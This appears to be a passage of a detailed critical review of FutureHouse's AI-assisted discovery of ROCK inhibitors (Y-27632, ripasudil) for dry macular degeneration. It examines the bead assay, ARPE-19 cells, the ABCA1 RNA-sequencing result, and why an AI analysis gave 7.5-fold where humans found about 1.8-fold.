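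For the preprint, the human analyst followed almost the same steps as Finch but added a step to remove the faint glow that cells give off even without beads in them. Wells without beads showed that this background was minimal. The analyst also plotted the number of cells left in each condition, which is useful because a toxic drug can distort the average by killing some cells and sparing others.

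This check is good evidence that Finch didn't make a serious error in handling the files. It can't reveal a fault in the experiment, because both analyses used the same data, and it probably wouldn't reveal one in the analysis plan, because both followed much the same plan. Dunnett's test treats each well as a separate sample, and all the wells held the same cell line, so a significant result means the effect would probably recur in more wells of these cells. The test doesn't measure how much the response varies between RPE cells from different people.

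A doubling would be useful if it carried over to patients, because it would roughly make up the deficit that Inana and colleagues found in cells from donors with AMD. However, they measured that deficit in patients' own cells, which were eating human outer segments.

### Bacteria instead of outer segments

The only reason that Ghareeb and colleagues give for replacing the outer segments that Robin had suggested with pHrodo beads is availability.

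RPE cells in a dish ingest many things, including yeast, algae and carbon particles, but they take up some more readily than others. Mayerson and Hall (1986), in *Rat retinal pigment epithelial cells show specificity of phagocytosis in vitro*, offered cultured rat RPE cells several kinds of particle. The cells bound 5 times as many rod outer segments as bacteria and ingested 140 times as many. Relative to the number bound, they ingested about 28 times as many outer segments as bacteria, so most of the preference arises after binding. The preference persisted when different particles were offered together.

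The likely reason is that outer segments use dedicated receptors, integrin αvβ5 for binding and MerTK for internalisation. The review *Retinal Pigment Epithelium Phagocytosis and Retinal Degenerative Diseases* cites experiments in which blocking the integrin cut binding by 84% but didn't affect internalisation.

Carr, Vugler and colleagues (2009), in *Molecular characterization and functional analysis of phagocytosis*, tested the swallowing step on RPE cells they had grown from human embryonic stem cells. They treated the cells with an antibody that blocks MerTK, then gave them either polystyrene beads or outer segments from pig eyes for five hours. The antibody significantly reduced the number of outer segments inside the cells but had no detectable effect on bead uptake. Carr and colleagues concluded that bead uptake is an inappropriate test of how well RPE cells function.

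Their experiment used plastic beads, so it doesn't prove that the bacterial particles in Robin's test also bypass MerTK. Cells can recognise molecules on the surface of bacteria, and these might engage a third set of receptors. Still, there is no good reason to expect a bacterium to enter an RPE cell by the same route as an outer segment, and the rat data suggest that it enters much less easily.

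This is a problem for the positive control, MFG-E8, which works by linking the lipid on an outer segment to integrin αvβ5. A bacterial particle doesn't have the same binding target, so if MFG-E8 raised the signal in Robin's test, it probably did so in some other way. That would show that the test can detect an increase in engulfment, but not that it involves the pathway RPE cells use in the eye. The test could completely miss a drug that improved only the binding of outer segments.

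This objection applies less to Y-27632 than it would to most drugs. Whichever receptor a particle binds, the cell uses actin to push its membrane around the particle, and ROCK affects the actin. A drug that makes this easier should help the cell engulf both bacteria and outer segments, although the size of the benefit could be quite different. Earlier experiments with ROCK inhibitors in other RPE cells also suggest this. The bead test is therefore fairly good at finding drugs that improve engulfment in general, so it may have favoured a ROCK inhibitor over the other candidates.

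The team's choice of beads was also common. *Impaired Bestrophin Channel Activity in an iPSC-RPE Model* reports feeding tiny plastic spheres to RPE cells from a patient with an inherited macular disease, and describes the method as already widely used. But the test is not especially difficult to do with outer segments. Carr and colleagues isolated theirs from pig eyes supplied by a slaughterhouse. *iPSC-Derived Retinal Pigment Epithelium Allografts Do Not Elicit Detrimental Effects in Rats* describes a flow cytometry test very similar to FutureHouse's, in which cells spent five hours with labelled outer segments. The researchers then detached the cells with the same commercial enzyme FutureHouse used, which also released segments stuck to the outside, and recorded 5,000 events per sample. FutureHouse could have kept the beads for the first screen and repeated the test with outer segments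 for the one or two drugs that worked.

Even tests with loose outer segments don't reproduce what happens in the eye, where the RPE appears to cut the tip from a living photoreceptor. The review *Phagocytosis by the retinal pigment epithelium* notes that some researchers prefer the term trogocytosis, which means one cell nibbling another. No test with loose particles of any kind can show whether a drug helps or hinders this cutting.

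### ARPE-19 as a substitute for the RPE

ARPE-19 cells come from the eye of a single 19-year-old donor and are easy to grow. In *Timeline of Achieving a Differentiated RPE Phenotype and Specialised Metabolism*, Matei, Grimes and colleagues (2026) counted 3,118 entries for the cells in the PubMed database in October 2026. They also criticise a large number of studies for using the cells while immature and in liquid rich in serum, a blood product that encourages cells to divide.

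Matei and colleagues grew ARPE-19 cells for four months in 1% serum with added nutrients, on a surface coated with proteins like those beneath the RPE. After one month the cells had many features of real RPE, such as a tight barrier and the proteins that recycle vitamin A. Pigment kept building up until the third month. The FutureHouse team used 10% serum, the amount Matei and colleagues gave their immature control cells, and waited seven days after the cells covered the well.

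Ghareeb and colleagues say that their cells showed signs of maturity by then, with pigment granules and the cobblestone pattern typical of RPE. They cite the 1996 paper that introduced the cell line, but this is weak support. According to research that Matei and colleagues review, ARPE-19 cells have since lost most of their original RPE features through repeated growth in laboratories, and many now have abnormal chromosomes.

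Markert, Klein and colleagues (2022) made a broader comparison, based on gene activity, in *Transcriptional comparison of adult human primary Retinal Pigment Epithelium*. They grew ARPE-19 cells, RPE cells from adult donors and RPE cells made from stem cells for a month, then scored them on 154 genes that are at least ten times as active in RPE as in other tissues. The stem-cell-derived cells scored about as high as the donors' cells, and ARPE-19 scored significantly lower. Matei and colleagues object to one comparison of this kind because the ARPE-19 cells had been kept in 10% serum. Robin's test also used 10% serum, so that objection doesn't support its use of ARPE-19.

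The evidence on phagocytosis is more mixed. Carr and colleagues found neither MerTK nor its messenger RNA in their ARPE-19 cells, but did find integrin αvβ5. *The Effect of Antioxidants on Photoreactivity and Phototoxic Potential* reports, however, that ARPE-19 cells express both receptors under suitable conditions. In *Differentiation of Human Protein-Induced Pluripotent Stem Cells*, flow cytometry showed no significant difference between ARPE-19 and stem-cell-derived RPE after 16 hours with labelled outer segments. *Ex-vivo models of the Retinal Pigment Epithelium (RPE) in long-term culture* found that outer segments reached the digestive compartments of mature ARPE-19 cells within a day.

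ARPE-19 cells can engulf outer segments, at least when grown well. It is unknown whether FutureHouse's cells could do this, because the researchers gave them only bacteria in the first test.

For a drug screen, the most important question is whether a treatment that changes uptake in ARPE-19 does the same in ordinary RPE cells. *Influence of a Very High-Molecular Weight Fucoidan from Laminaria hyperborea* reports two substances that reduced uptake in ordinary RPE cells but not in ARPE-19. The researchers gave a seaweed extract to ARPE-19 cells and to RPE cells taken directly from pigs, then fed both latex beads. The extract had no significant effect on ARPE-19, but it cut uptake in the pig cells from about seven beads per cell to three. A substance that provokes inflammation also reduced uptake only in the pig cells. Some of the difference may be due to species, and the treatments lasted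 three days instead of a few hours. Still, testing either substance only on ARPE-19 would have missed the harm to phagocytosis.

*Dysregulation of a lncRNA within the TNFRSF10A locus activates cell death pathways*, which used ARPE-19 cells, accepts the criticism that they are unsuitable in most circumstances as a model of human RPE. It defends its results as basic cell biology that doesn't depend on the cells resembling human RPE. Ghareeb and colleagues can't use that defence, because they were looking for a treatment.

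The weakness of ARPE-19 matters more for a ROCK inhibitor than for many other drugs. Matei and colleagues cite work showing that immature ARPE-19 cells look and behave more like fibroblasts, the cells that build connective tissue, than like RPE. Fibroblasts in a dish are typically full of the stress fibres that a ROCK inhibitor dissolves. If FutureHouse's cells were similar, the twofold figure could easily be too high for mature cells, although the direction of the effect is probably real, given the work by Müller and co-workers. Growing ARPE-19 in low serum for a month and repeating the test with outer segments at several doses would be a cheap way to check.

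## The RNA-sequencing experiment and the ABCA1 gene

After Y-27632 raised the signal in the bead test, Robin recommended measuring how the drug changed gene activity in RPE cells. Rodriques and colleagues say the aim was to find changes that might explain the extra phagocytosis. The main result was a threefold rise in the activity of *ABCA1*, the gene for one of the pumps that remove lipids from RPE cells. Ghareeb and colleagues call *ABCA1* a "possible novel target" in both versions of their abstract.

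Ripasudil's effect on the actin skeleton could explain the extra phagocytosis without any change in gene activity. RNA sequencing could still reveal a second mechanism, but it would also detect changes caused by the extra phagocytosis and unrelated side effects of the drug.

### Counting messenger RNA

A cell uses a gene by copying it into messenger RNA and then making protein from the copy. RNA sequencing counts these copies for thousands of genes at once. The FutureHouse team used the bulk version, which pools the RNA of all the cells in a well to give an average. The method doesn't show how much protein the cells made or what the protein did.

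The researchers ran a second phagocytosis experiment with Y-27632 on ARPE-19 cells and extracted the cells' RNA. A sequencing machine read short stretches of it. A human scientist sorted the reads by sample and aligned each one to its place in the human genome. A program then counted the reads for each gene. The abstract credits Robin with all the data analyses, but Finch started from these counts.

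The scientist aligned twelve samples, and Finch compared six of them, presumably three with Y-27632 and three without. The preprint describes the controls inconsistently, as "untreated" in the methods, "wildtype" in one caption and treated with DMSO in another. DMSO would be the right control, because otherwise some of the differences in gene expression could be due to the solvent.

Finch used DESeq2, a standard program for this task. DESeq2 first corrects for some samples having more reads than others. It then estimates how much each gene normally varies between samples of the same kind. Three samples are too few to do this well for one gene, so the program also uses information from genes with similar counts. Finally, it tests each gene with

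$$z = \frac{\hat{\beta}}{\mathrm{SE}(\hat{\beta})}$$

where $\hat{\beta}$ is the estimated fold change on a base-2 logarithmic scale and SE is its standard error. On this scale a doubling is +1 and a halving is −1.

Testing 20,000 genes at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 1,000 false positives if the drug did nothing. DESeq2 therefore adjusts the P values, normally by ranking the genes from smallest to largest P value and multiplying each P value by the number of genes divided by its rank. If researchers accept every gene with an adjusted P value below 0.05, they should expect no more than about 5% of them to be false positives. Finch also required a gene's activity to have more than doubled or fallen by more than half.

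### Eight runs on the same data

Because Finch's results vary from run to run, the team combined eight runs. For each gene, they plotted the percentage of runs in which Finch found that its expression had risen or fallen. Ghareeb and colleagues write that Finch identified the same genes in over 50% of the runs, or at least five of the eight.

Agreement between Finch's runs is easy to reach in such a routine analysis. DESeq2 gives the same results for the same counts and settings, so any disagreement must come from Finch's decisions, such as whether to drop genes with low expression before testing or where to set the cut-offs. A gene whose expression rose 2.1-fold might pass in one run and fail in the next. The consensus is useful for such borderline genes, but *ABCA1* expression changed so clearly that any sensible analysis would have found it.

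The eight runs all analyzed data from the same experiment. If someone had swapped two samples or used an odd batch of cells, every run would have repeated the error. The human analysis gave similar results, but it would have repeated the error too because it used the same data.

### What changed

*ABCA1* activity rose threefold, with an adjusted P value of 2.13 × 10⁻⁸³. Clinical Laboratory International gives the same threefold figure for the 2026 *Nature* paper.

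A P value this small means the estimate is about 19 or 20 times its standard error. A threefold rise is 1.58 on the log2 scale, so the standard error is about 0.08, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2.7-fold to 3.4-fold. The rise in these cultures is therefore real and quite precisely measured. The P value doesn't show whether the rise caused the extra phagocytosis. It also doesn't measure importance, because a very active gene produces more reads, which allow a more precise estimate and a smaller P value.

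*ABCA1* is the only gene with changed expression that Ghareeb and colleagues discuss individually, and they justify the choice by its connections to macular disease. But genetic studies have linked AMD to dozens of regions of the genome, so a long list of such genes is likely to include one connected to the disease by chance. The result would be more convincing if Robin had predicted the change in *ABCA1* before seeing the data.

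Finch also looked for patterns among the changed genes using Gene Ontology, a public catalogue that labels genes by the processes they take part in. Suppose 1% of all the tested genes have the label "autophagy". Among 500 changed genes, chance alone would give about five with that label, so finding 20 would suggest that the drug affects autophagy. Finch found this kind of excess for three processes:

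- the organisation of actin filaments
- signalling by small GTPases, the group of switch proteins that includes RhoA and RAC1
- autophagy, in which a cell digests its own worn-out parts

The first two are expected from a drug that blocks an enzyme under RhoA's control. Autophagy is more interesting because it shares digestive compartments with phagocytosis. Ghareeb and colleagues suggest that Y-27632 helps the cell both take in particles and clear them afterwards. But the analysis combined genes whose expression rose with genes whose expression fell, so it doesn't by itself show whether autophagy sped up or slowed down. The bead test mainly measured uptake, so there is no direct evidence yet of faster clearance.

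### How ABCA1 works in the RPE

ABCA1 removes the cholesterol and phospholipids left over from outer segments by moving them from the inner to the outer face of the cell membrane and loading them onto carrier proteins. This starts forming high-density lipoprotein (HDL) particles, which also carry cholesterol in the blood. A related pump, ABCG1, adds more lipid to these particles.

The cell makes more of these pumps when cholesterol builds up. Some of the cholesterol turns into oxysterols, which activate the liver X receptors (LXR). Despite their name, these receptors also work in the RPE, where they turn on the *ABCA1* gene. According to the review *Cholesterol homeostasis in the vertebrate retina*, human RPE has all the known parts of this export system, and ARPE-19 cells release fat-carrying particles that resemble those in blood. So the cell line may be a better model for studying cholesterol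 export than for studying how the RPE eats outer segments.

The clearest evidence that the RPE needs ABCA1 comes from mice. Storti, Klee and colleagues deleted the genes for two pumps, ABCA1 and ABCG1, in the RPE alone, as reported in *Impaired ABCA1/ABCG1-mediated lipid efflux in the mouse retinal pigment epithelium* (2019). At two months, the RPE cells were full of fat droplets, and some types of stored cholesterol had risen as much as 100-fold. By four months, the retina responded more weakly to light and immune cells had gathered around the damaged RPE. By six months, patches of RPE cells had died, along with the photoreceptors above them.

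The deletion didn't work in every cell, and the damage appeared mainly where the genes were missing, which makes the experiment more convincing. Deleting *ABCA1* alone was enough to cause the early build-up of fat, while deleting *ABCG1* alone had no visible effect. The fat droplets also formed when the team used a virus to delete the genes in adult mice, so the problem isn't only developmental.

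Peters, Ebner and colleagues (2022), in *Regulation of ABCA1 by AMD-Associated Genetic Variants and Hypoxia in iPSC-RPE*, found much the same in human cells. They disabled *ABCA1* in stem cells and turned them into RPE cells, which exported no detectable cholesterol to the carrier protein apoA-I and accumulated fat. A drug that activates LXR increased export in normal cells but not in cells without ABCA1.

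### Cholesterol export and AMD

Losing ABCA1 completely clearly harms the RPE in mice, but it is much less clear that people with AMD have too little of it or would benefit from more.

Large genetic studies have linked AMD to two neighbouring variants in *ABCA1*, but the link is weak. Peters and colleagues cite an odds ratio of about 0.9 for the protective versions, which would lower a 10% chance of AMD to about 9%. A weak variant can still point to a good drug target, because a drug may change a protein's activity far more than the variant does. But to use the link, researchers need to know whether the risky version increases or decreases ABCA1, and the evidence conflicts.

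Storti and colleagues compared blood-derived cells from three people with two copies of the risky version and three with two copies of the protective one. After LXR was activated, the cells with the risky version made less *ABCA1* messenger RNA. Peters and colleagues, from the same laboratory, expected the same result in RPE cells but found the opposite. They grew RPE from six people with AMD, three with each version, and the cells with the risky version had more ABCA1 RNA and protein. Those cells still exported less cholesterol when the researchers loaded it into them directly. When the cells took in cholesterol by digesting outer segments, the difference disappeared or slightly reversed. Each group had only three people, so other genetic differences between them could explain any of these results.

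People with the risky version tend to have more HDL in their blood, according to the review *Molecular Genetic Mechanisms in Age-Related Macular Degeneration*. Because ABCA1 starts the formation of HDL, this suggests that ABCA1 is more active, rather than less, in at least some of their tissues.

People with Tangier disease have two faulty copies of *ABCA1*. If ABCA1 mattered as much to the human retina as it does to the retina in these mice, one would expect them to lose their sight, but Peters and colleagues know of no reported eye problem other than a cloudy cornea in some patients. The disease is so rare that doctors could have missed a mild or late retinal problem, but the lack of reports is still evidence against the simple explanation that weak ABCA1 causes AMD.

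Low oxygen may be a better reason to expect low ABCA1 in ageing eyes. Drusen, a thicker Bruch's membrane and weaker blood flow in the choroid could reduce the RPE's oxygen supply. When Peters and colleagues kept human RPE cells in 4% oxygen for three days, *ABCA1* RNA fell to a quarter of its normal level, and fat inside the cells rose about 15-fold. An LXR-activating drug reduced the fat but didn't eliminate it.

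More recent work also supports targeting cholesterol more generally. In June 2025, WashU Medicine announced a study of mice and human blood plasma suggesting that correcting problems in cholesterol metabolism could prevent AMD.

Ghareeb and colleagues also note that apolipoprotein E, which accepts lipids from ABCA1, has its own links to AMD, which is reasonable support for the pathway. They add that ABCA1 belongs to the same family as ABCA4, a known target in macular disease. This second argument is weak because ABCA4 handles by-products of vitamin A, and faults in it cause Stargardt disease, an inherited condition that usually begins much earlier in life than AMD.

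Storti and colleagues had already raised the possibility of an AMD therapy that boosts ABCA1, and Peters and colleagues had proposed activating the gene with LXR drugs. Robin's experiment added evidence that a ROCK inhibitor raises the gene's activity in an RPE cell line.

### The experiment used a different drug

In the RNA-sequencing experiment, the cells received Y-27632, not ripasudil, according to the body of the 2025 preprint by Ghareeb and colleagues. The preprint's abstract, however, says Robin proposed the experiment to explain how ripasudil increases phagocytosis, and the Nature abstract, as quoted by Marginal Revolution, repeats this claim. Rodriques and colleagues and Tran both place the experiment before the team found ripasudil. Clinical Laboratory International's account of the Nature paper places it afterward, but the identical threefold figure suggests that it describes the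 same experiment.

Ripasudil may well raise *ABCA1* too, since it and Y-27632 both block ROCK. However, drugs of this kind usually also block some other enzymes, which differ from drug to drug. The second round of testing used ripasudil at 100 µM, five times the dose of Y-27632, which makes effects on other enzymes more likely. The abstract presents the increase in *ABCA1* as a finding about ripasudil, but for now it is only a reasonable guess.

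### Whether ABCA1 could cause the extra phagocytosis

The timing makes it unlikely that ABCA1 is the main cause. If the researchers followed the schedule of the first test, the cells had only about four hours with the drug to copy the gene into RNA, make the protein and move it to the cell membrane early enough to affect how many particles they took in. ROCK inhibition changes actin much faster than that.

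ABCA1 also normally acts after engulfment, when the cell gets rid of lipids that came from the engulfed material. It could affect uptake indirectly, since removing cholesterol changes the properties of the membrane, but RPE cells seem able to take up outer segments without it. The droplets in Storti and colleagues' mice contained a fatty acid typical of outer segments, which led the team to think that the RPE had kept engulfing them without either pump. In Peters and colleagues' experiments, cells with more ABCA1 bound and took up about as many outer segments as cells with less.

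Phagocytosis can increase even when ABCA1 falls. The review *Strategies to gain novel Alzheimer's disease diagnostics and therapeutics* describes experiments in which two statins, drugs that lower cholesterol production, had this effect in macrophages, the immune system's main scavenger cells. A related pump, ABCA7, rose at the same time and may have partly compensated for the drop in ABCA1.

The link more plausibly runs the other way, with increased phagocytosis raising *ABCA1*. Ghareeb and colleagues concede that any treatment that strongly increases phagocytosis might produce the same gene changes. *Apoptotic cells induce a phosphatidylserine-dependent homeostatic response* provides good evidence for such an effect in macrophages, which raised ABCA1 and exported more cholesterol when they recognised dying cells. Phosphatidylserine, the lipid that also marks the tips of outer segments,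 was enough to trigger the increase in export. Inana and colleagues' results with umbilical cord cells fit this pattern, because the fluid that restored uptake in RPE cells from AMD donors also increased *ABCA1* activity.

Robin's test, however, used particles of *E. coli*, which contains no cholesterol, so cholesterol from the engulfed material can't explain the rise in *ABCA1*, as it might in the eye. If engulfment caused the rise, it probably did so through a signal at the cell surface. That signal may depend on what the cell eats. In *Efferocytosis induces a novel SLC program to promote glucose uptake*, RNA sequencing showed that cells eating dying cells changed the activity of 33 genes for transport proteins, but cells engulfing antibody-coated targets didn't show the same pattern.

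The team may already have the data to tell whether the drug raises *ABCA1* directly or through engulfment. The twelve aligned samples included cells with Y-27632, cells without it and cells with beads. If they were three samples each of four combinations (with and without the drug, with and without beads), the team could compare the drug's effect with and without beads. A threefold rise in *ABCA1* without beads would mean that the drug acts on the gene directly, while a rise only in cells with beads would mean that the effect depends on engulfment. The preprint reports only one comparison, of six samples.

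### Earlier evidence linking ROCK to cholesterol export

A direct effect of the drug is plausible, because researchers had already linked ROCK to cholesterol export in other cells. Zhou, Mei and colleagues found in *Rho-associated coiled-coil-containing kinase 2 deficiency in bone marrow-derived cells* that removing ROCK2, one of the enzyme's two forms, from cells made in the bone marrow increased cholesterol export and reduced fatty plaque build-up in arteries. An increase in ABCA1 is an obvious possible cause of the extra export, though cells can also export cholesterol in other ways. Robin's result therefore looks like a known effect appearing in another type of cell.

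Blocking ROCK might raise *ABCA1* through the switch protein RAC1. Fond, Lee and colleagues traced the rise of *ABCA1* in macrophages to BAI1, a surface receptor that recognises dying cells and signals through RAC1. The rise was larger in mice engineered to make more BAI1. RAC1 and ROCK often work against each other, so blocking ROCK could strengthen this signal, which would increase both engulfment and *ABCA1* without either increase causing the other.

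Evidence from macrophages may not apply to the RPE. *Inhibition of Mitogen-Activated Protein Kinase Erk1/2 Promotes Protein Degradation* reports that blocking the enzymes Mek1/2 lowered ABCA1 in liver and ovary cells, whereas earlier work had found that it raised ABCA1 in macrophages. The review *Role of Macrophages and RhoA Pathway in Atherosclerosis* also describes the effects of RhoA and ROCK on the heart and arteries as often contradictory, depending on the cells involved.

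### Experiments that would settle it

The most direct test is to remove ABCA1 and repeat the phagocytosis assay with Y-27632. Peters and colleagues have already made human RPE cells without ABCA1 and matching cells that still have it. Cells without ABCA1 accumulate fat, which might slow their uptake whether or not they receive the drug, so researchers should compare how much the drug changes uptake in each type. If Y-27632 doubled uptake in both, ABCA1 would have no part in the effect. If it doubled uptake in normal cells but raised it by only half in cells without ABCA1, about half of the drug's benefit would depend on ABCA1.

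Some of the other useful experiments are even simpler:

| Experiment | If ABCA1 causes the extra uptake | If ABCA1 is only a marker |
|---|---|---|
| Give Y-27632 to cells without ABCA1 | The drug has little or no effect | The drug works as usual |
| Raise ABCA1 with an LXR drug and leave ROCK alone | Uptake rises | Uptake stays the same |
| Stop cells from making new proteins, then add Y-27632 | The extra uptake disappears | The extra uptake remains |
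| Measure ABCA1 protein and uptake every 30 minutes | ABCA1 rises first | Uptake rises first |

None of these experiments is perfect alone. LXR drugs affect many other genes that control lipids, and stopping protein production for too long harms cells. But the third experiment would take a day and would test the idea behind the RNA-sequencing study. If the extra uptake appears without new proteins, changes in gene activity can't explain it.

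The team could also check ABCA1's role by measuring *ABCA1* after each of its roughly 20 drug treatments to see whether it rises and falls with phagocytosis. The preprint's table of doses includes rolipram at 10 µM. *Cyclic AMP-specific phosphodiesterase 4 inhibitors promote ABCA1 expression and cholesterol efflux* reports that rolipram raises ABCA1 in macrophages, with half its maximum effect on cholesterol export at 1 to 2 µM. The table also includes simvastatin, a statin, and statins can lower ABCA1. A close match between *ABCA1* and phagocytosis wouldn't prove that ABCA1 causes the extra uptake, but a poor match would make this much less likely.

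ABCA1 could be worth targeting even if it has no role in uptake. An RPE cell that engulfs more outer segments has more lipid to dispose of, so a drug that increased both uptake and export would be better than one that increased uptake alone. The preprint doesn't report cholesterol export, which is the important measurement here, and the amount of ABCA1 is a poor substitute. In Peters and colleagues' low-oxygen experiment, *ABCA1* RNA fell by three quarters but export fell by only about 10%. *Akt Inhibition Promotes ABCA1-Mediated Cholesterol Efflux to ApoA-I through Suppressing mTORC1* reports that a drug increased export through ABCA1 without changing the amount of the protein in the cells.

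A threefold rise in RNA could therefore mean a large increase in cholesterol export or almost none. To find out, researchers could load RPE cells with fluorescent cholesterol, treat them with ripasudil instead of Y-27632, and measure how much of the cholesterol reaches the surrounding liquid. Peters and colleagues used a test of this kind, which takes about three days.

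## The second round of drugs and the size of ripasudil's effect

Besides suggesting the RNA-sequencing experiment, Robin used the results of the first bead test to draw up a second list of drugs. The FutureHouse team tested ten of them, and ripasudil raised the signal the most. The size of the increase is less clear, because the team has published three figures for it, one about four times as large as the other two.

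### From one ROCK inhibitor to another

After a round of tests, Robin writes conclusions from Finch's results and uses them to propose new drugs. Ghareeb and colleagues say that Robin used the first round's results this way when it proposed ripasudil, which blocks the same enzyme as Y-27632. According to Rodriques and colleagues, the team then tested the new drugs in the same experiment as the old ones.

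Pharmacologists routinely try close relatives of a compound that works, so this step needed little insight. It was still useful, because doctors already prescribe ripasudil for the eye, while Y-27632 is a laboratory compound. That makes ripasudil the better candidate even if the two drugs work equally well.

It is harder to say whether Robin needed the first results to find ripasudil. Robin's list for glaucoma, made without any experiments, includes both Y-27632 and ripasudil, so a second list for dry AMD might have included ripasudil even without those results. The team could check this by generating the list 20 times with the first results and 20 times without them, then comparing how often ripasudil ranks near the top. HyperAI Super Neural's *Robin Integrates 550 Papers in 30 min, Closing the AI‑Driven Research Loop*, a summary of the Nature paper, puts the cost of one run at about $10.76,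 so all 40 would cost around $430.

The preprint's table of doses lists the drugs from both rounds together, so it doesn't show which were the other nine drugs in the second round. The table includes the immunosuppressant rapamycin, the statin simvastatin, and KL001, which became the second candidate in the Nature paper.

This table lists implausibly high doses for two drugs, 16 mM for resveratrol, a plant compound, and 10 mM for siponimod, a multiple sclerosis drug. If the treated wells contained 0.5% solvent like the control wells, the team would have needed stock solutions 200 times as concentrated as these doses. For siponimod, that means about a kilogram of drug per litre of solvent. Both figures are probably misprints for micromolar, which is a thousand times smaller. If they are correct, the drugs may well have poisoned the cells. Either way, a poor result for these two drugs would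 be weak evidence about whether they could work.

### Three figures for the same drug

All three published figures compare cells given ripasudil with DMSO controls:

| Fold change | Analysis | Version |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | Finch | Preprint, main text |
| 1.75 | Human scientist | Preprint, main text and supplement; also reported for the Nature paper by *Put the Lab in the Loop* |
| 1.89 | Robin, which uses Finch for this | Nature paper, as quoted by Clinical Laboratory International |

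The preprint gives the first two figures in one sentence, with the human one in brackets and no comment on the gap between them. Finch's number probably came first because Ghareeb and colleagues wanted Robin to produce all the analyses in the main text.

The 7.5-fold figure should have looked suspicious because ripasudil and Y-27632 block the same enzyme, and Y-27632 had not quite doubled the signal in the first round. The size of the effect also matters for what the drug might do in patients. Inana and colleagues found about half the normal uptake in cells from donors with AMD. A 7.5-fold increase would take such cells to nearly four times the normal level. A 1.75- to 1.89-fold increase would bring them to roughly 88–95% of normal, if the effect carried over to those cells and to outer segments.

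The Nature figure probably comes from a new analysis of the old data. *Put the Lab in the Loop* gives the human result for the Nature paper as 1.75, the same as in the preprint, and a repeat of the whole experiment would be unlikely to match it to two decimal places. Clinical Laboratory International says the 1.89 came from "follow-up testing", but this could mean the second round.

If so, 1.75 and 1.89 come from two analyses of the same experiment. They differ by 8%, which is normal when two people, or a person and a program, draw their own gates. Because they agree this closely, it is fairly safe to say that ripasudil raised the signal to somewhat less than double in those wells. A repeat might well give a slightly smaller effect, because chance usually inflates the best of ten results in a noisy test.

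### How an analysis could turn 1.75 into 7.5

A fold change is a ratio, so it is very sensitive to anything that changes the number on the bottom. Background subtraction, which takes the faint glow of cells without particles off every reading, does this. If the control signal is $C$, the drug signal is $D$ and the background is $b$, the corrected fold change is

$$F = \frac{D - b}{C - b}$$

The following numbers are invented to show the effect:

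| Background subtracted | Control | Ripasudil | Fold change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,750 | 1.75 |
| 157 | 843 | 1,593 | 1.89 |
| 850 | 150 | 900 | 6.0 |
| 885 | 115 | 865 | 7.5 |
| 900 | 100 | 850 | 8.5 |

The difference between drug and control is 750 in every row. Subtracting a small background hardly affects the fold change, but when the background makes up most of the control signal, a small error in estimating it has a large effect. Raising the background estimate from 850 to 900 increases the fold change from 6 to 8.5.

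So subtracting a background equal to 88% of the control signal would turn 1.75 into 7.5. There is no evidence that this happened, and some evidence against it. The human analyst found the background minimal, so Finch would have had to subtract far too much to produce the gap, and it normally didn't subtract background at all.

Gating fits the description of the two analyses better. According to the preprint's supplement, the human analyst gated out the background, which suggests that the analyst discarded cells that glowed no more than cells without beads. Suppose 10% of control cells contain particles and glow at 1,000, 43% of treated cells contain particles and glow at 1,750, and all other cells are dark. The fold change among the glowing cells alone is 1.75. The average signal across all cells is 100 in the control and about 750 with the drug, a fold change of about 7.5.

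In that case both figures would be correct, and the larger one would be a better measure of total uptake. But the two methods should then also have disagreed in the first round, where *Put the Lab in the Loop* reports that Finch and the human got the same result for Y-27632. The drop to 1.89 in the Nature paper also suggests that the researchers no longer trusted the 7.5 figure.

Other gating errors seem too small to explain the 4.3-fold gap. For example, counting two cells stuck together as one can at most double the average signal, even if every event in the drug wells is a pair and none in the control wells is.

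Normalisation could produce a gap of that size. Finch's published prompt describes three plates, and differences in the cells, the particles or the timing can make one plate read brighter than another. The safest method is to divide each drug's signal by the DMSO signal on its own plate. If Finch had instead divided ripasudil's signal by the DMSO signal from a plate that was 4.3 times dimmer, the result would have been 7.5. That is a large difference between plates, and the prompt included instructions to look for such differences and correct them. But it didn't define a fold change. Finch was instructed to calculate the average fluorescence of each treatment, so Finch or the researchers had to choose how to turn those averages into a ratio.

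The figure of 7.5 could also be a misplaced decimal point in 0.75. Subtracting the control from a signal of 1.75 times the control leaves 0.75, and the human analyst plotted the signal both with and without this subtraction. The matching digits could easily be a coincidence.

FutureHouse's announcement doesn't explain the change. Rodriques and colleagues updated it on the day the Nature paper came out, but they call ripasudil the "new top hit" without giving a fold change. Tran's 2025 interview with two of the researchers doesn't mention the disagreement either. *Put the Lab in the Loop* follows the figures of 1.89 and 1.75 with the researchers' remark that biological data are inherently ambiguous to interpret. The same phrase appears in the preprint, in a general passage on how Robin analyses data, so they didn't write it to explain the correction. Ambiguity is also a weak explanation for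 a fourfold gap in the cells' average brightness.

The answer may be easy to find, because Ghareeb and colleagues say that all of Finch's runs are available through FutureHouse's platform. Anyone who opened the notebook behind the 7.5 figure could see which cells Finch kept and which values it divided to get that number.

### Whether ripasudil beat Y-27632

Ghareeb and colleagues report that ripasudil outperformed Y-27632, and Clinical Laboratory International repeats this in its account of the Nature paper. The claim looked secure with a figure of 7.5 for ripasudil but is much weaker with 1.89, because *Put the Lab in the Loop* gives "nearly 2x" for Y-27632 in the first round.

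Results from different rounds aren't directly comparable, because the cells and particles may have behaved differently in each. According to the preprint's description of its second-round plot, ripasudil had a greater effect than Y-27632, so the team probably tested the two side by side. But the text gives no second-round figure for Y-27632, so the size of the difference is unknown.

The cells also received five times as much ripasudil (100 µM) as Y-27632 (20 µM), because the team used the highest dose of each drug it found in the literature. For ripasudil, Ghareeb and colleagues cite a laboratory study of glaucoma caused by a viral eye inflammation. Neither that study nor the corneal study behind the Y-27632 dose was designed to find the best dose for phagocytosis.

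A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose the fold change at concentration $c$ is

$$F(c) = 1 + E\,\frac{c}{c + K}$$

where $E$ is the largest increase the drug can produce and $K$ is the concentration that produces half of it. Take two drugs that are identical, both with $E = 1$, so that each can at most double the signal. If $K$ is 20 µM, the one given at 20 µM produces a 1.50-fold signal and the one given at 100 µM a 1.83-fold signal. The second seems clearly better, although there is nothing to choose between them.

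If $K$ is only 1 µM, the two results are 1.95 and 1.99. Both drugs are then close to their maximum effect, so the unequal doses hardly matter and a clear lead for ripasudil would need another explanation. Ripasudil might inhibit ROCK more completely, or at 100 µM it might also inhibit other enzymes that affect uptake. The preprint tested only one dose of each drug, so its data can't show which case applies.

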